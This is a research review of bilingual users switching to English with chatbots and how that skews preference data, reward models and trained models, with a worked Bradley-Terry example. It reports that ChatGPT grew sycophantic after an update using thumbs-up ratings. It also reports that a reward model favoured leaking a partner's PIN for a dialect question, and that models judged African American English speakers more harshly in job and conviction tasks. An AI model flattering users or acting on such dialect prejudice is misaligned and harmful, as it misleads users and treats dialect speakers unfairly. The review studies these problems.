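| They use the language they want the answer in | 45 |
| It depends on the task, the audience or their mood | 32 |
| More technical information is available in English | 27 |
| They want to practise a language, such as English | 26 |
| They don't know another language well enough | 26 |

Some people associated English with more reliable answers, especially when they asked for images. But the researchers did not count these comments separately, so it is unclear how common this reason was. Many of the other reasons for switching would remain even if chatbots were equally good in both languages. For example, someone who needs an English email may find it easier to ask for it in English, and someone who wants to practise English has to use it.

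The split between work and personal life also suggests that answer quality only partly explains why people switch, since a belief that English gets better answers would be a reason to use it for both. People may care more about accuracy at work, but they may also have learned the relevant terms in English or have to share the result with foreign colleagues. The students in Curaçao and Aruba may have varied their language by topic too, though the evidence for this was weak.

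The comments came from about a third of the survey's chatbot users. Graduates made up 69% of the whole sample, compared with about 15% of Italy's population. Italians with less education may have different reasons, or may have no choice of language.

English was even more common among the freelance writers. More than 90% of those who used AI worked mainly in English, and nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English. Many of these writers usually work in English, so using it with a chatbot may not be a switch for them.

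The task of writing a local advertisement is a better test because the final text had to be in a language other than English. Even so, 10 of the 36 writers first prompted the chatbot in English. Ivanova and colleagues chose the participants partly because they had rated chatbots poorly in other languages or had described problems in detail, so these writers may have been more likely than others to expect trouble and to use English to avoid it.

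One respondent said she hardly ever used her native language because, since leaving her village, she had not met anyone who spoke it. Her use of English with a chatbot may be part of a wider change in how she speaks. If so, better answers in her native language would not reverse that change.

### Do habits outlast the gap?

People who switched to English because a chatbot was bad at their language may not notice when it improves and so keep using English. Among the freelance writers, 60% of the multilingual respondents who used AI only in English had never tried another language. Some avoided Swahili, Bulgarian, Turkish, Tagalog or Georgian because they wrongly believed that chatbots did not support them. This resembles the belief, described earlier, that conversational agents are monolingual.

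A bad early experience can have the same effect. Suppose a Swahili speaker tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, found its Swahili poor and switched to English. In OpenAI's tests, that model answered 62.1% of the science questions correctly in Swahili and 80.3% in English. GPT-4o later scored 86.5% in Swahili, higher than the older model's score in English. If she always wrote in English, she would not notice that the Swahili answers had improved.

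*Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the only experiment on how a bad experience in one language affects later use. The researchers asked 32 bilingual writers to produce two advertisements for a wildlife charity with an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. Half started with English and half with Spanish. The assistant used a small Llama model that followed instructions less well in Spanish than in English.

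The writers who started with English asked the assistant to draft English text 28 times in total, while those who had already used it in Spanish did so 10 times. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people judged the English assistant by their experience with the Spanish one, even though the two tasks were separate. The writers had to use both languages, so the experiment can't show whether people switch to English. If anything, it suggests that a bad experience in another language can put people off using AI in English.

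The evidence for this is weak. The writers who started with English used the drafting feature more than the other group in both English and Spanish. A good first impression could explain this, but so could a few keen users in a group of only 16. The study also did not establish that the writers noticed any difference in quality, and readers gave similar amounts to the charity whichever language the writers had used first.

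Some people who now write to ChatGPT in Burmese may once have used English with it, which would mean that the habit of using English can be broken. To help show how strong the habit is, researchers could compare bilingual people who joined before a model's Burmese improved sharply with similar people who joined afterwards. If the newcomers wrote mostly in Burmese while the earlier users continued in English, habit would be a likely explanation.

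A company could also test whether false beliefs keep people using English. It could show a randomly chosen half of its bilingual users a short notice, in their own language, that the chatbot now handles that language well. If many of them switched to that language within days, their beliefs about the chatbot had probably kept them from using it. If they read the notice and kept using English, the cause would more likely be habit, practice at writing English or a preference for English sources.

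## How does switching distort preference data?

When a Hindi speaker asks a chatbot a question and judges its answers in English, her choice becomes English preference data, usually with no record of her home language. Such switching can distort the data through selection, measurement or dilution.

Selection is a problem if people who stay in Hindi want different things from people who switch, because the Hindi votes then misrepresent Hindi speakers as a group. Measurement is a problem if the same person prefers different answers when reading in Hindi and in English. Dilution occurs when the switchers' votes are combined with those of other English users, who greatly outnumber them.

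All three are distortions only relative to a target, here what Hindi speakers would prefer if they all judged in Hindi. There is direct evidence that English dominates many preference datasets, but the evidence that switching distorts them is mostly indirect.

### Who judges, and in which language

English has dominated preference data from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In a survey of the contractors, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

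Many of these annotators presumably spoke Tagalog, Bengali or another language at home. Their job required English, whereas chatbot users choose it, but the annotators may still have judged differently than they would have in their own languages.

Later projects recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, often about their values or issues that divide their communities. But they recruited only English speakers, so PRISM covers hardly any languages other than English.

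*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers. Most of the raters worked in a language other than English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset with a multilingual part, for which fluent speakers judged the answers.

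Volunteers also supply preferences on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025. *Search Arena* (2025) covers models that search the web and draws on 11,650 users in 136 countries.

| Dataset | Who judged | Language |
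|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Over 96% English |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | 99% English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid raters in five countries | 34% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 paid raters in 77 countries and regions | 20% in a multilingual part with 13 languages |
| Arena, 2025 release | Visitors to the website | Slightly more than half English |
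| Search Arena | Visitors to the website | 58.3% English |

The share of English on Arena seems to have fallen. *WildChat* (2024) reports that English made up 78% of the turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older collection of chats linked to the same site. *Whose Facts Count?* found a similar share in its sample of that collection. Chinese accounted for only 1.8% of conversations in the sample, although Chinese speakers make up an estimated 19.4% of internet users. As with ChatGPT, the drop in English may come from new users rather than from people who have stopped switching.

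Researchers also discard many of the votes and chats in languages other than English. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) keeps only the English-language votes from Arena. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from a newer version of WildChat with 2,110,103 distinct conversations and keeps only the 1,016,665 in English, fewer than half. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) keeps other languages but groups Arena's 126 language labels into English, Polish, Russian, Chinese and "Other", which puts Hindi and German votes in the same category.

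Such choices can be reasonable for the research question, but they exclude people who stay in their own language and count people who switch as English users.

Chat logs also influence which questions paid raters see. Wang and colleagues took the multilingual prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. They chose languages roughly in proportion to their presence in that collection. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, and Hindi does not appear. If many Hindi speakers were writing to ChatGPT in English at the time, their switching may have helped keep Hindi out of a dataset made two years later.

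### What companies collect from users

Companies can also learn from the people who use their chatbots. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out, and those who opt out can still rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. When a Claude user rates an answer this way, Anthropic stores the entire conversation with the rating.

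These ratings can enter training directly. OpenAI said its April 2025 update to ChatGPT included an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company thought this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI also tests candidate models on small groups of users and looks at their ratings and side-by-side preferences.

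These users choose their own language, so all three distortions can affect their ratings. A Hindi speaker who gives a thumbs up to an English answer looks like any other satisfied English user. A company could learn more by comparing one account's ratings across languages, but researchers can't do this with anonymous public votes.

### A worked example

In the *REALITYTEST* survey described earlier, 13% of the Hindi group mainly used AI in Hindi. Suppose 100 Hindi speakers divide the same way, so that 13 keep using Hindi and 87 switch to English. This split comes from the survey, but all the other figures in the example are invented.

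Each of the 100 people compares the same two answers, A and B. If they all judged in Hindi, 60% would prefer A. Of the 13 who stay with Hindi, 80% prefer A, which accounts for 10.4 of the 60 votes (the figures are averages over many similar groups). The other 49.6 votes would come from the 87 switchers, so 57% of them would prefer A if they judged in Hindi.

However, they judge in English, where only 45% of them prefer A. Their votes join those of 1,000 other English users, 30% of whom prefer A, so A gets about 339 of the 1,087 English votes, or 31%.

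Reward models commonly turn such shares into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. To convert a share of votes into a score difference, we take the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 60% gives ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = +0.41. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on this principle.

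| Whose votes | Prefer A | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 Hindi speakers, judging in Hindi | 60% | +0.41 |
| The 13 who stay, judging in Hindi | 80% | +1.39 |
| The 87 who switch, if they judged in Hindi | 57% | +0.28 |
| The 87 who switch, judging in English | 45% | −0.20 |
| The 87 and 1,000 other English users | 31% | −0.79 |

The reward difference goes from +0.41 to −0.79, so the model learns to give B a higher reward than A, although most Hindi speakers would prefer A. Losing the 13 stayers accounts for about 0.12 of this 1.20 drop, the change in the switchers' judgements for 0.48, and pooling for 0.59.

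Selection has a large effect on the Hindi votes, even though it looks minor in this breakdown. Treating the 13 stayers as typical would give a difference of +1.39, more than three times the true figure.

If a company had put all the votes into one pool regardless of language, the Hindi speakers would have been outvoted even if none of them had switched. With all 100 voting in Hindi, A would have got 360 of the 1,100 votes (32.7%), for a difference of −0.72. With switching, and with the 13 Hindi votes also in the pool, the difference is −0.76, so switching has little effect on a reward model trained on pooled votes.

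But a reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, so it can learn to score answers to Hindi questions differently from answers to English ones. If all Hindi speakers kept writing in Hindi, it could learn the correct value for Hindi, +0.41. Because most switch to English, it learns +1.39 for Hindi from the unusual minority who don't switch, and −0.79 for English from a pool in which Hindi speakers are a very small share.

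The size of each effect depends on the invented figures. There would be no dilution if the other 1,000 users also preferred A at a rate of 45%, and no selection problem if stayers and switchers had the same preferences, so we need to know how much these groups differ in practice.

### Do the people who stay differ from those who switch?

In the Italian survey described earlier, graduates were more likely than other users to write to chatbots in English. Votes in Italian are therefore likely to come disproportionately from people with less education. Respondents did not compare any answers, so the survey doesn't show whether the two groups prefer different ones.

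Experience with a chatbot may also affect who keeps using their own language or dialect with it. In *Verbal feedback modulates language choice and risk-taking in Chinese-English bilinguals* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants announced bets in a coin-drawing game in Chinese or English and heard the result in the same language. They were more likely to change language after bad news than after good news.

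If chatbot users react the same way, those who get a poor answer in Hindi will tend to switch to English, and those who get a good one will tend to stay. The remaining Hindi ratings would then come mostly from people who had received good answers, and a company that looked at them might conclude that its chatbot's Hindi needed little work. But this is an inference from a betting game, and a chatbot user annoyed by a bad answer might stay just long enough to give it a thumbs down.

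A few enthusiasts can make the votes in a small language even less typical. LMArena lets people continue a conversation after voting and vote again on new answers. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session contained 118. Such a session would have little effect among the tens of thousands of votes in English, but it could noticeably shift the result in a language with only a few hundred.

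### Would the same person judge differently in English?

Studies of bilinguals suggest that people sometimes judge differently in a second language, but the studies used questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games rather than chatbot answers.

In 2005 the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing compared students in 24 countries who answered the same questions in English or in their own language. Differences between countries were smaller among those who answered in English. If the same holds for preference data, votes in English will make people in India, Brazil and Italy look more alike than they are.

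The following year, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues reported that Spanish–English bilinguals described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish. The shifts were modest and matched the direction of the differences between English speakers in the United States and Spanish speakers in Mexico. A person who presents herself differently in English might also want a different tone from a chatbot, but the researchers didn't test that.

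The best-known results come from *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), in which Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one experiment, 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. In another, the figures were 18% and 44%. When people could save the five by pulling a switch instead, about 80% said yes in either language.

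In the worked example, the switchers' support for A falls by 12 percentage points when they judge in English, close to the smaller of the two footbridge effects. But few requests to a chatbot are as emotionally charged as deciding whether to push a man to his death. Choosing between two birthday presents may be more like the switch version of the trolley problem, where language made no difference, so the example could easily exaggerate the effect for everyday questions.

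The footbridge effect is also less reliable than these figures suggest. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found a smaller average effect than the larger of the two effects Costa and colleagues reported. Some experiments found none, including a 2018 study by Franziska Čavar and Agnieszka Tytus with highly proficient speakers of Croatian and German. In 2020, Alexandra Dylman and Marie-France Champoux-Larsson found no effect when Swedish speakers used English, which many Swedes hear every day.

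These failures matter because people who switch to English with a chatbot often know English well. Those who use English daily for work may judge much the same way in both languages. People with weaker English may be more affected, but they may also be less likely to switch.

In Yang and colleagues' game, participants chose Chinese over English after hearing a good result in Chinese, but a good result in English did not make them favour either language. They also took more risks after good results than after bad ones. This supports the broader idea that language and decisions affect each other, but it doesn't show that people would rank two answers differently in Chinese and English.

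Weaker English could also add noise, because someone who misses an awkward phrase or misreads a sentence may choose almost at random. If a fifth of the 87 switchers' votes were random, their 57% for A would fall to about 56% (0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 50%). Random errors can move a result towards 50% but not past it, so a fall to 45% would require people to change their preferences in a consistent direction.

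The materials for a direct test already exist. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, with several answers each, for a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, and professional translators put them into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Researchers could randomly assign Hindi–English bilinguals to judge the same answers in one language or the other. If each person made one judgement, about 270 people in each language would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 45%, while detecting a smaller effect would require many more people.

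### The answers people never see

A person's vote also depends on which answers the chatbot offers, and these can vary with the language of the question. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models on two scales of values, one running from secular and rational to traditional and religious, and the other from self-expression to survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of the preferences in the survey. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Models may have improved since this 2025 comparison, but it shows that the same request can produce a different selection of answers in another language.

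Suppose a religious woman in India tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, then votes for the better of two answers. If she writes in Hindi, one answer might mention her faith, whereas in English both might recommend patience and talking to friends. Her English vote would then record which secular answer she preferred, but not that she had wanted one that mentioned her faith. This could happen even if language had no effect on her judgement.

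Dataset builders can reduce the problem by asking models for more varied answers. When Zhang and colleagues took four ordinary answers to the same prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method for the Community Alignment dataset. It helps both people who switch to standard English and people who keep using their own language or dialect, because it does not depend on the language of the question.

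### Why switching makes a minority hard to find

A large group can outvote any small one. In the worked example, the 87 switchers cast only 8% of the English votes. Even if all of them had chosen A, A's share would have been 36%.

Researchers can find a minority's votes and analyse them separately when its members vote in their own language, but they can't identify the votes of Hindi speakers who vote in English. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that the language of the prompt is the only information in Arena's data that identifies a voter's group. The study uses 26,172 English votes, and many or very few of them could come from people who speak Hindi, Tagalog or Yoruba at home.

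Switching also weakens comparisons between languages. Suppose researchers compare Hindi votes with English ones to find out whether Hindi speakers and other users prefer different answers. Hindi speakers who switched are counted in the English group, where they may move its average closer to the Hindi one and make the difference look too small. But the Hindi group contains only people who kept writing in Hindi, who may be unusual, and that can make the difference look too large. Without knowing who switched, the researchers can't tell which error is bigger.

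PRISM avoids part of this problem because Kirk and colleagues linked each participant's ratings to their country of birth, country of residence and English proficiency. Researchers can pick out the ratings of people who probably speak another language at home, but they can't tell how those people would have rated responses in that language.

### Can reweighting repair the data?

Survey researchers often correct for missing people by giving extra weight to similar people they did reach. If one in four people with a certain background stays in Hindi, each vote from that person counts four times, once for the voter and three times for similar people who switched. This is called inverse probability weighting, because the weight is 1 divided by the probability of staying.

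Giving every stayer the same weight would not change A's share of the votes. If each of the 13 votes in the worked example counted 7.7 times (1 ÷ 0.13), A would still have 80%. The method needs information that helps to predict both who stays and what they prefer.

Suppose we know which language each person uses at work. The figures below are invented but fit the worked example.

| Language at work | People | Stay in Hindi | Prefer A when judging in Hindi | Weight of each stayer's vote |
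|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20 | 10 | 88% | 2 |
| English | 80 | 3 | 53% | 26.7 |

Without weights, the ten stayers from Hindi-speaking workplaces outnumber the other three, and A gets 80%. With weights, the ten represent 20 people and the three represent 80, so A's share is 0.20 × 88% + 0.80 × 53% = 60%, which is the correct figure for all 100 Hindi speakers.

The correction makes the result less reliable, because three people now represent 80. If one of them had unusual taste, the result would change a great deal. The 13 weighted votes contain only about as much information as five unweighted ones.

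It also assumes that, among people with the same working language, those who stay and those who switch have the same preferences. The three people who work in English but write to chatbots in Hindi may do so because they care deeply about the language, and for the same reason they may want different answers than their colleagues do. Weighting by workplace would not correct for that difference.

If none of the 80 had stayed, the method would fail because their probability of staying would be zero, and 1 divided by zero is undefined. The researchers would have Hindi votes only from people who work in Hindi, and they would estimate A's share at 88%. This may be the usual situation for languages whose speakers almost all switch.

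Researchers could reweight the English votes instead. If they knew which voters spoke Hindi, they could separate the 87 from the other 1,000 and remove the effect of dilution. A's share would rise from 31% to 45%. Reweighting couldn't raise it to the 57% A would have received in Hindi, because it doesn't change which answer each voter chose.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* raises the related possibility of giving more weight to raters from a minority group when an answer particularly affects that group. This too requires a record of which raters belong to the group. An easy first step would be to ask Arena's voters which languages they speak at home. An optional question would be enough, although the people who chose to answer it might not be typical either.

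### Paying people to judge in their own language

A more direct solution is to recruit people who might otherwise switch and have them read and judge answers in their own language, which addresses the measurement problem. Recruiting them can also reduce selection bias, because the researchers choose whom to include instead of relying on volunteers who happen to prefer Hindi.

Community Alignment comes closest to this. Its raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and a typical rater made 67 comparisons. Conversations ran for several turns, and the raters wrote every prompt after the first themselves, so they weren't limited to questions researchers had thought of. Zhang and colleagues also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries.

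Hired raters can still differ from the people they represent. Raters who join a data-labelling platform are probably more comfortable with computers than most Hindi speakers. Raters who usually write to chatbots in English may also find it strange to judge formal written Hindi, and this could affect their votes.

Raters can be required to use English even when they judge answers in another language. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues chose raters who were fluent in the language of each prompt and told them to mark down answers in an unexpected language. But each rater also had to justify the choice in 10 to 50 English words. Someone who has to explain in English why a Korean answer sounds rude might instead give a reason that is easier to translate, such as a factual error. Whether this happened is unknown.

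Wang and colleagues also collected three to five judgements for each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This filtering guards against careless raters, but it could also discard the judgement of the one rater who noticed something the others missed, such as a phrase that is offensive in one region.

Wang and colleagues' results also show why it is hard to compare panels in different languages. Raters in the multilingual part expressed weaker preferences than those in the other parts. This could be a cultural difference, but the researchers suggest it could also be because a different company managed the multilingual raters, or because their prompts came from an older and possibly easier collection.

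Governments can collect preference data more cheaply by attracting volunteers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbot answers in French. The site has collected several hundred thousand prompts in a language that accounts for only about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the project is expanding to other countries, starting with Denmark. This makes French votes plentiful and easy to find, but French speakers who prefer to use English with chatbots may never visit the site, so the selection problem remains.

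None of this yet helps the student from Curaçao, because neither Community Alignment nor HelpSteer3-Preference includes Papiamentu. They don't include any African languages either. A large company could afford a panel of a few hundred people for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, but it would need to find raters who are comfortable reading the language as well as speaking it.

### Do people ask for the same things in every language?

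If people want the same things from chatbots whatever language they use, it might matter little whose votes a company collects. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that they do. The study used a language model to sort requests from Chatbot Arena and WildChat by type, with 10,000 requests in each of six languages. Writing tasks were the most common type in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, at 30–45% of requests. Programming varied more, from 6% in German to 17% in Russian.

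The tasks are broadly similar, at least for these six languages, which is good evidence against one possible source of distortion. If French speakers mostly wanted recipes and English speakers mostly wanted computer code, pooling their votes would mix quite different tasks.

But people who make the same request can want different answers. A wedding speech is a writing task in every language, but a speech that suits a wedding in Moscow may be too solemn for one in Madrid. The study's categories are too broad to show such differences, and it counted requests rather than comparing which answers people chose.

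All six languages also have plenty of digital text and very many speakers. Wu and colleagues caution that Arena and WildChat users may not represent the general population. Anyone who had switched from Hindi or Yoruba would be counted under English, so the comparison can't show whether switchers ask for the same things as other English users.

### What the votes themselves show

Arena's votes suggest that preferences vary with language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* compares votes on English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts for each pair of models. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn votes had a 42% to 47% chance of coming from language groups that favoured different models. In most of these pairs, the English group favoured one model and the other three groups favoured the other.

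These figures come from small samples. In the pair with the most disagreement, English voters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the other three groups preferred Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The data included 54 English comparisons of these two models, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. With five votes, one person can decide which model a language group appears to prefer. The measure also records only which model each group favoured, so a narrow majority counts as much as a large one.

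The study picked out the five most extreme pairs from the more than 200 that its 23 models can form, and some large reversals would appear among so many pairs by chance. However, giving more weight to languages whose voters were poorly served by the overall ranking improved the results for those languages on votes held back for testing, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

The differences also may not reflect taste. Polish voters may have preferred Gemini because it wrote better Polish. If so, a Polish speaker who switched to English could sensibly prefer Claude. Her vote would be accurate for the English answers, and would mislead a company only if it used the vote to decide which model to offer people in Polish.

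For at least one trait, restricting the data to English made no difference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether people in the Community Alignment dataset tended to choose answers that agreed with them more. They showed almost no preference either way, both in English and across all the languages together. In the English data, they chose the answer that agreed with them more in 16.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed with them less in 15.7%.

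That result shows that English data doesn't always give a misleading picture. But it concerns a single trait, and English votes made up 28.7% of the full set, so the English and full-set results partly rest on the same votes. Like the Arena study, it also compares different people. Measuring the distortion directly would require the same person to judge the same chatbot answers in two languages, and none of the studies described here has done that.

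## What happens when models are trained on those preferences?

Distorted preference data affects users only if a company trains a chatbot on it and the distortion passes from people's choices to a reward model, then from the reward model to the chatbot. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly by testing existing models. No study described here has compared a chatbot trained on the votes of people who switch to standard English with one trained on the votes of people who keep using their own language or dialect, so any effect of switching on a chatbot's behaviour is still an inference.

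### How reward models score dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. It used the 1,843 items without computer code from RewardBench, a test that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. Software rewrote the questions and answers using ten rules for the dialect's grammar and ten that imitate its pronunciation in spelling. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score.

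All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same answer in the two varieties. Every model scored the standard version higher on average, by roughly half to one standard deviation. The models gave standard answers higher scores even when the question was in dialect, so training a chatbot with them would make it more likely to answer dialect speakers in standard English.

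The rewriting software may explain part of this. Dialect speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one rewritten answer contained "uploat" for "upload". If a reward model gives this answer a low score, the cause may be the odd spelling rather than the dialect.

Results were mixed for text written by people. Mire and colleagues compared how models scored 2,365 real dialect texts, mostly tweets, and standard versions written by people. Six models favoured the standard versions, nine favoured the dialect and two had no significant preference. But the models were built to score answers to questions, and these texts had no question attached.

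*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models, including newer ones, on an adapted version of the reasoning questions that dialect speakers had rewritten for Lin and colleagues. Each model scored the same answer with the question in standard English and in dialect. Eight models gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Average scores were higher with standard English for algorithm questions and higher with dialect for logic and planning questions.

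These results don't show that reward models have become fairer, because Yang changed only the questions, while Mire and colleagues also changed the answers. This matters because training mainly depends on how a reward model ranks different answers to the same question. A preference for answers in standard English over answers in dialect changes that ranking, but adding 0.4 points to every answer whenever the question is in standard English does not.

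### What reaches the chatbot

A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking correlated closely (0.85) with Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2023 Gallup poll. Yet Starling itself ranked countries much as the model it was built from did.

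Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these seldom came up in training, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers. The same could apply to dialect. If a chatbot never drafts an answer in African American English, the reward model cannot give one a low score, so it would not be the reason the chatbot answers in standard English.

Ryan and colleagues also tested models before and after each stage of training. For dialect, they used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a word and another guesses it. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English, and the models had to guess the word from the transcript. Before they were trained to follow instructions, the models guessed 5–8% of the words, with a gap of about one percentage point between the varieties. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows the gains, in percentage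 points, for two models built from the same base model, Mistral.

| Model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Accuracy improved for all three groups, but most for Americans. Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, which comes after that stage, made much less difference, although it significantly improved one model's results in American English.

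These are small models from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The scores are also weak evidence about switching to standard English, because GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preferences for three of the four finished chatbots. The languages people choose with chatbots could have affected those preferences only indirectly, for example through the questions GPT-4 was given.

Training meant for English also improved the models in many other languages. On a reading test covering nine languages, scores rose in most and didn't fall significantly in any. But on a test of finding answers in a passage, all four chatbots did worse in Bengali than the base models they were built from. One of them, Tülu, was trained on about 1.3 million example conversations, only 71 of them in Bengali.

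The models' opinions also moved towards American ones. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', and after training they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Agreement with Americans also grew relative to Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Meta had not released the version trained only on example answers, so Llama 2's shift could come from the example answers, the preferences or both.

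### Prejudice that human feedback did not remove

Training on human feedback can improve what a model says about a group without changing how it responds to the group's dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models the same statement in two varieties of English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. These prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans by name.

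The study compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see what the feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The group's name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement was significant when the prompt named the group, but the change for dialect was small and not significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it. Their evidence is limited because they used only nine prompts, which could have missed a modest effect on dialect, and because OpenAI had changed more than the human feedback between the two models.

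The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, most of which had not been trained on human feedback, tended to assign less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

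Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two varieties equally. When dialect speakers switch to standard English, raters rarely see dialect, which could keep such examples scarce today. But switching can hardly explain the original finding, because OpenAI trained that version of GPT-3.5 before it released ChatGPT.

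More recent models still associate dialects with stereotypes. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) used 260 statements in four varieties to test how ten models judged tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English when the models judged tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave tweets in African American English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones.

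The pattern also appears in Dutch. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch street variety with words from Papiamento, Moroccan languages and other sources. They asked models to match words to names typical of people with or without a migration background. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Dutch people who did a similar task scored 0.84. Linking a variety to migrants is not itself a negative judgement, but it can bring other stereotypes.

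These 2026 studies show that the associations persist in newer models, but none isolates the effect of human feedback. The evidence that feedback training fails to remove the associations still comes mainly from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Preferences that carry over between languages

English preference data can also make a chatbot better in other languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) further trained a model that already handled 23 languages. They trained one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on the same number split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each version's answers with the original model's. The table covers only languages left out of the preference training, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

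| Languages in the preference training | New version's answer was better | Original model's answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | 54.9% | 35.5% |

Training on English preferences alone helped, and training on a mixture of languages helped much more. With the mixture, the model won 55.5% of comparisons in English instead of 47.5%, even though only a fifth of the training prompts were in English. These results are for reinforcement learning. With direct preference optimisation, the gains in other languages were much smaller.

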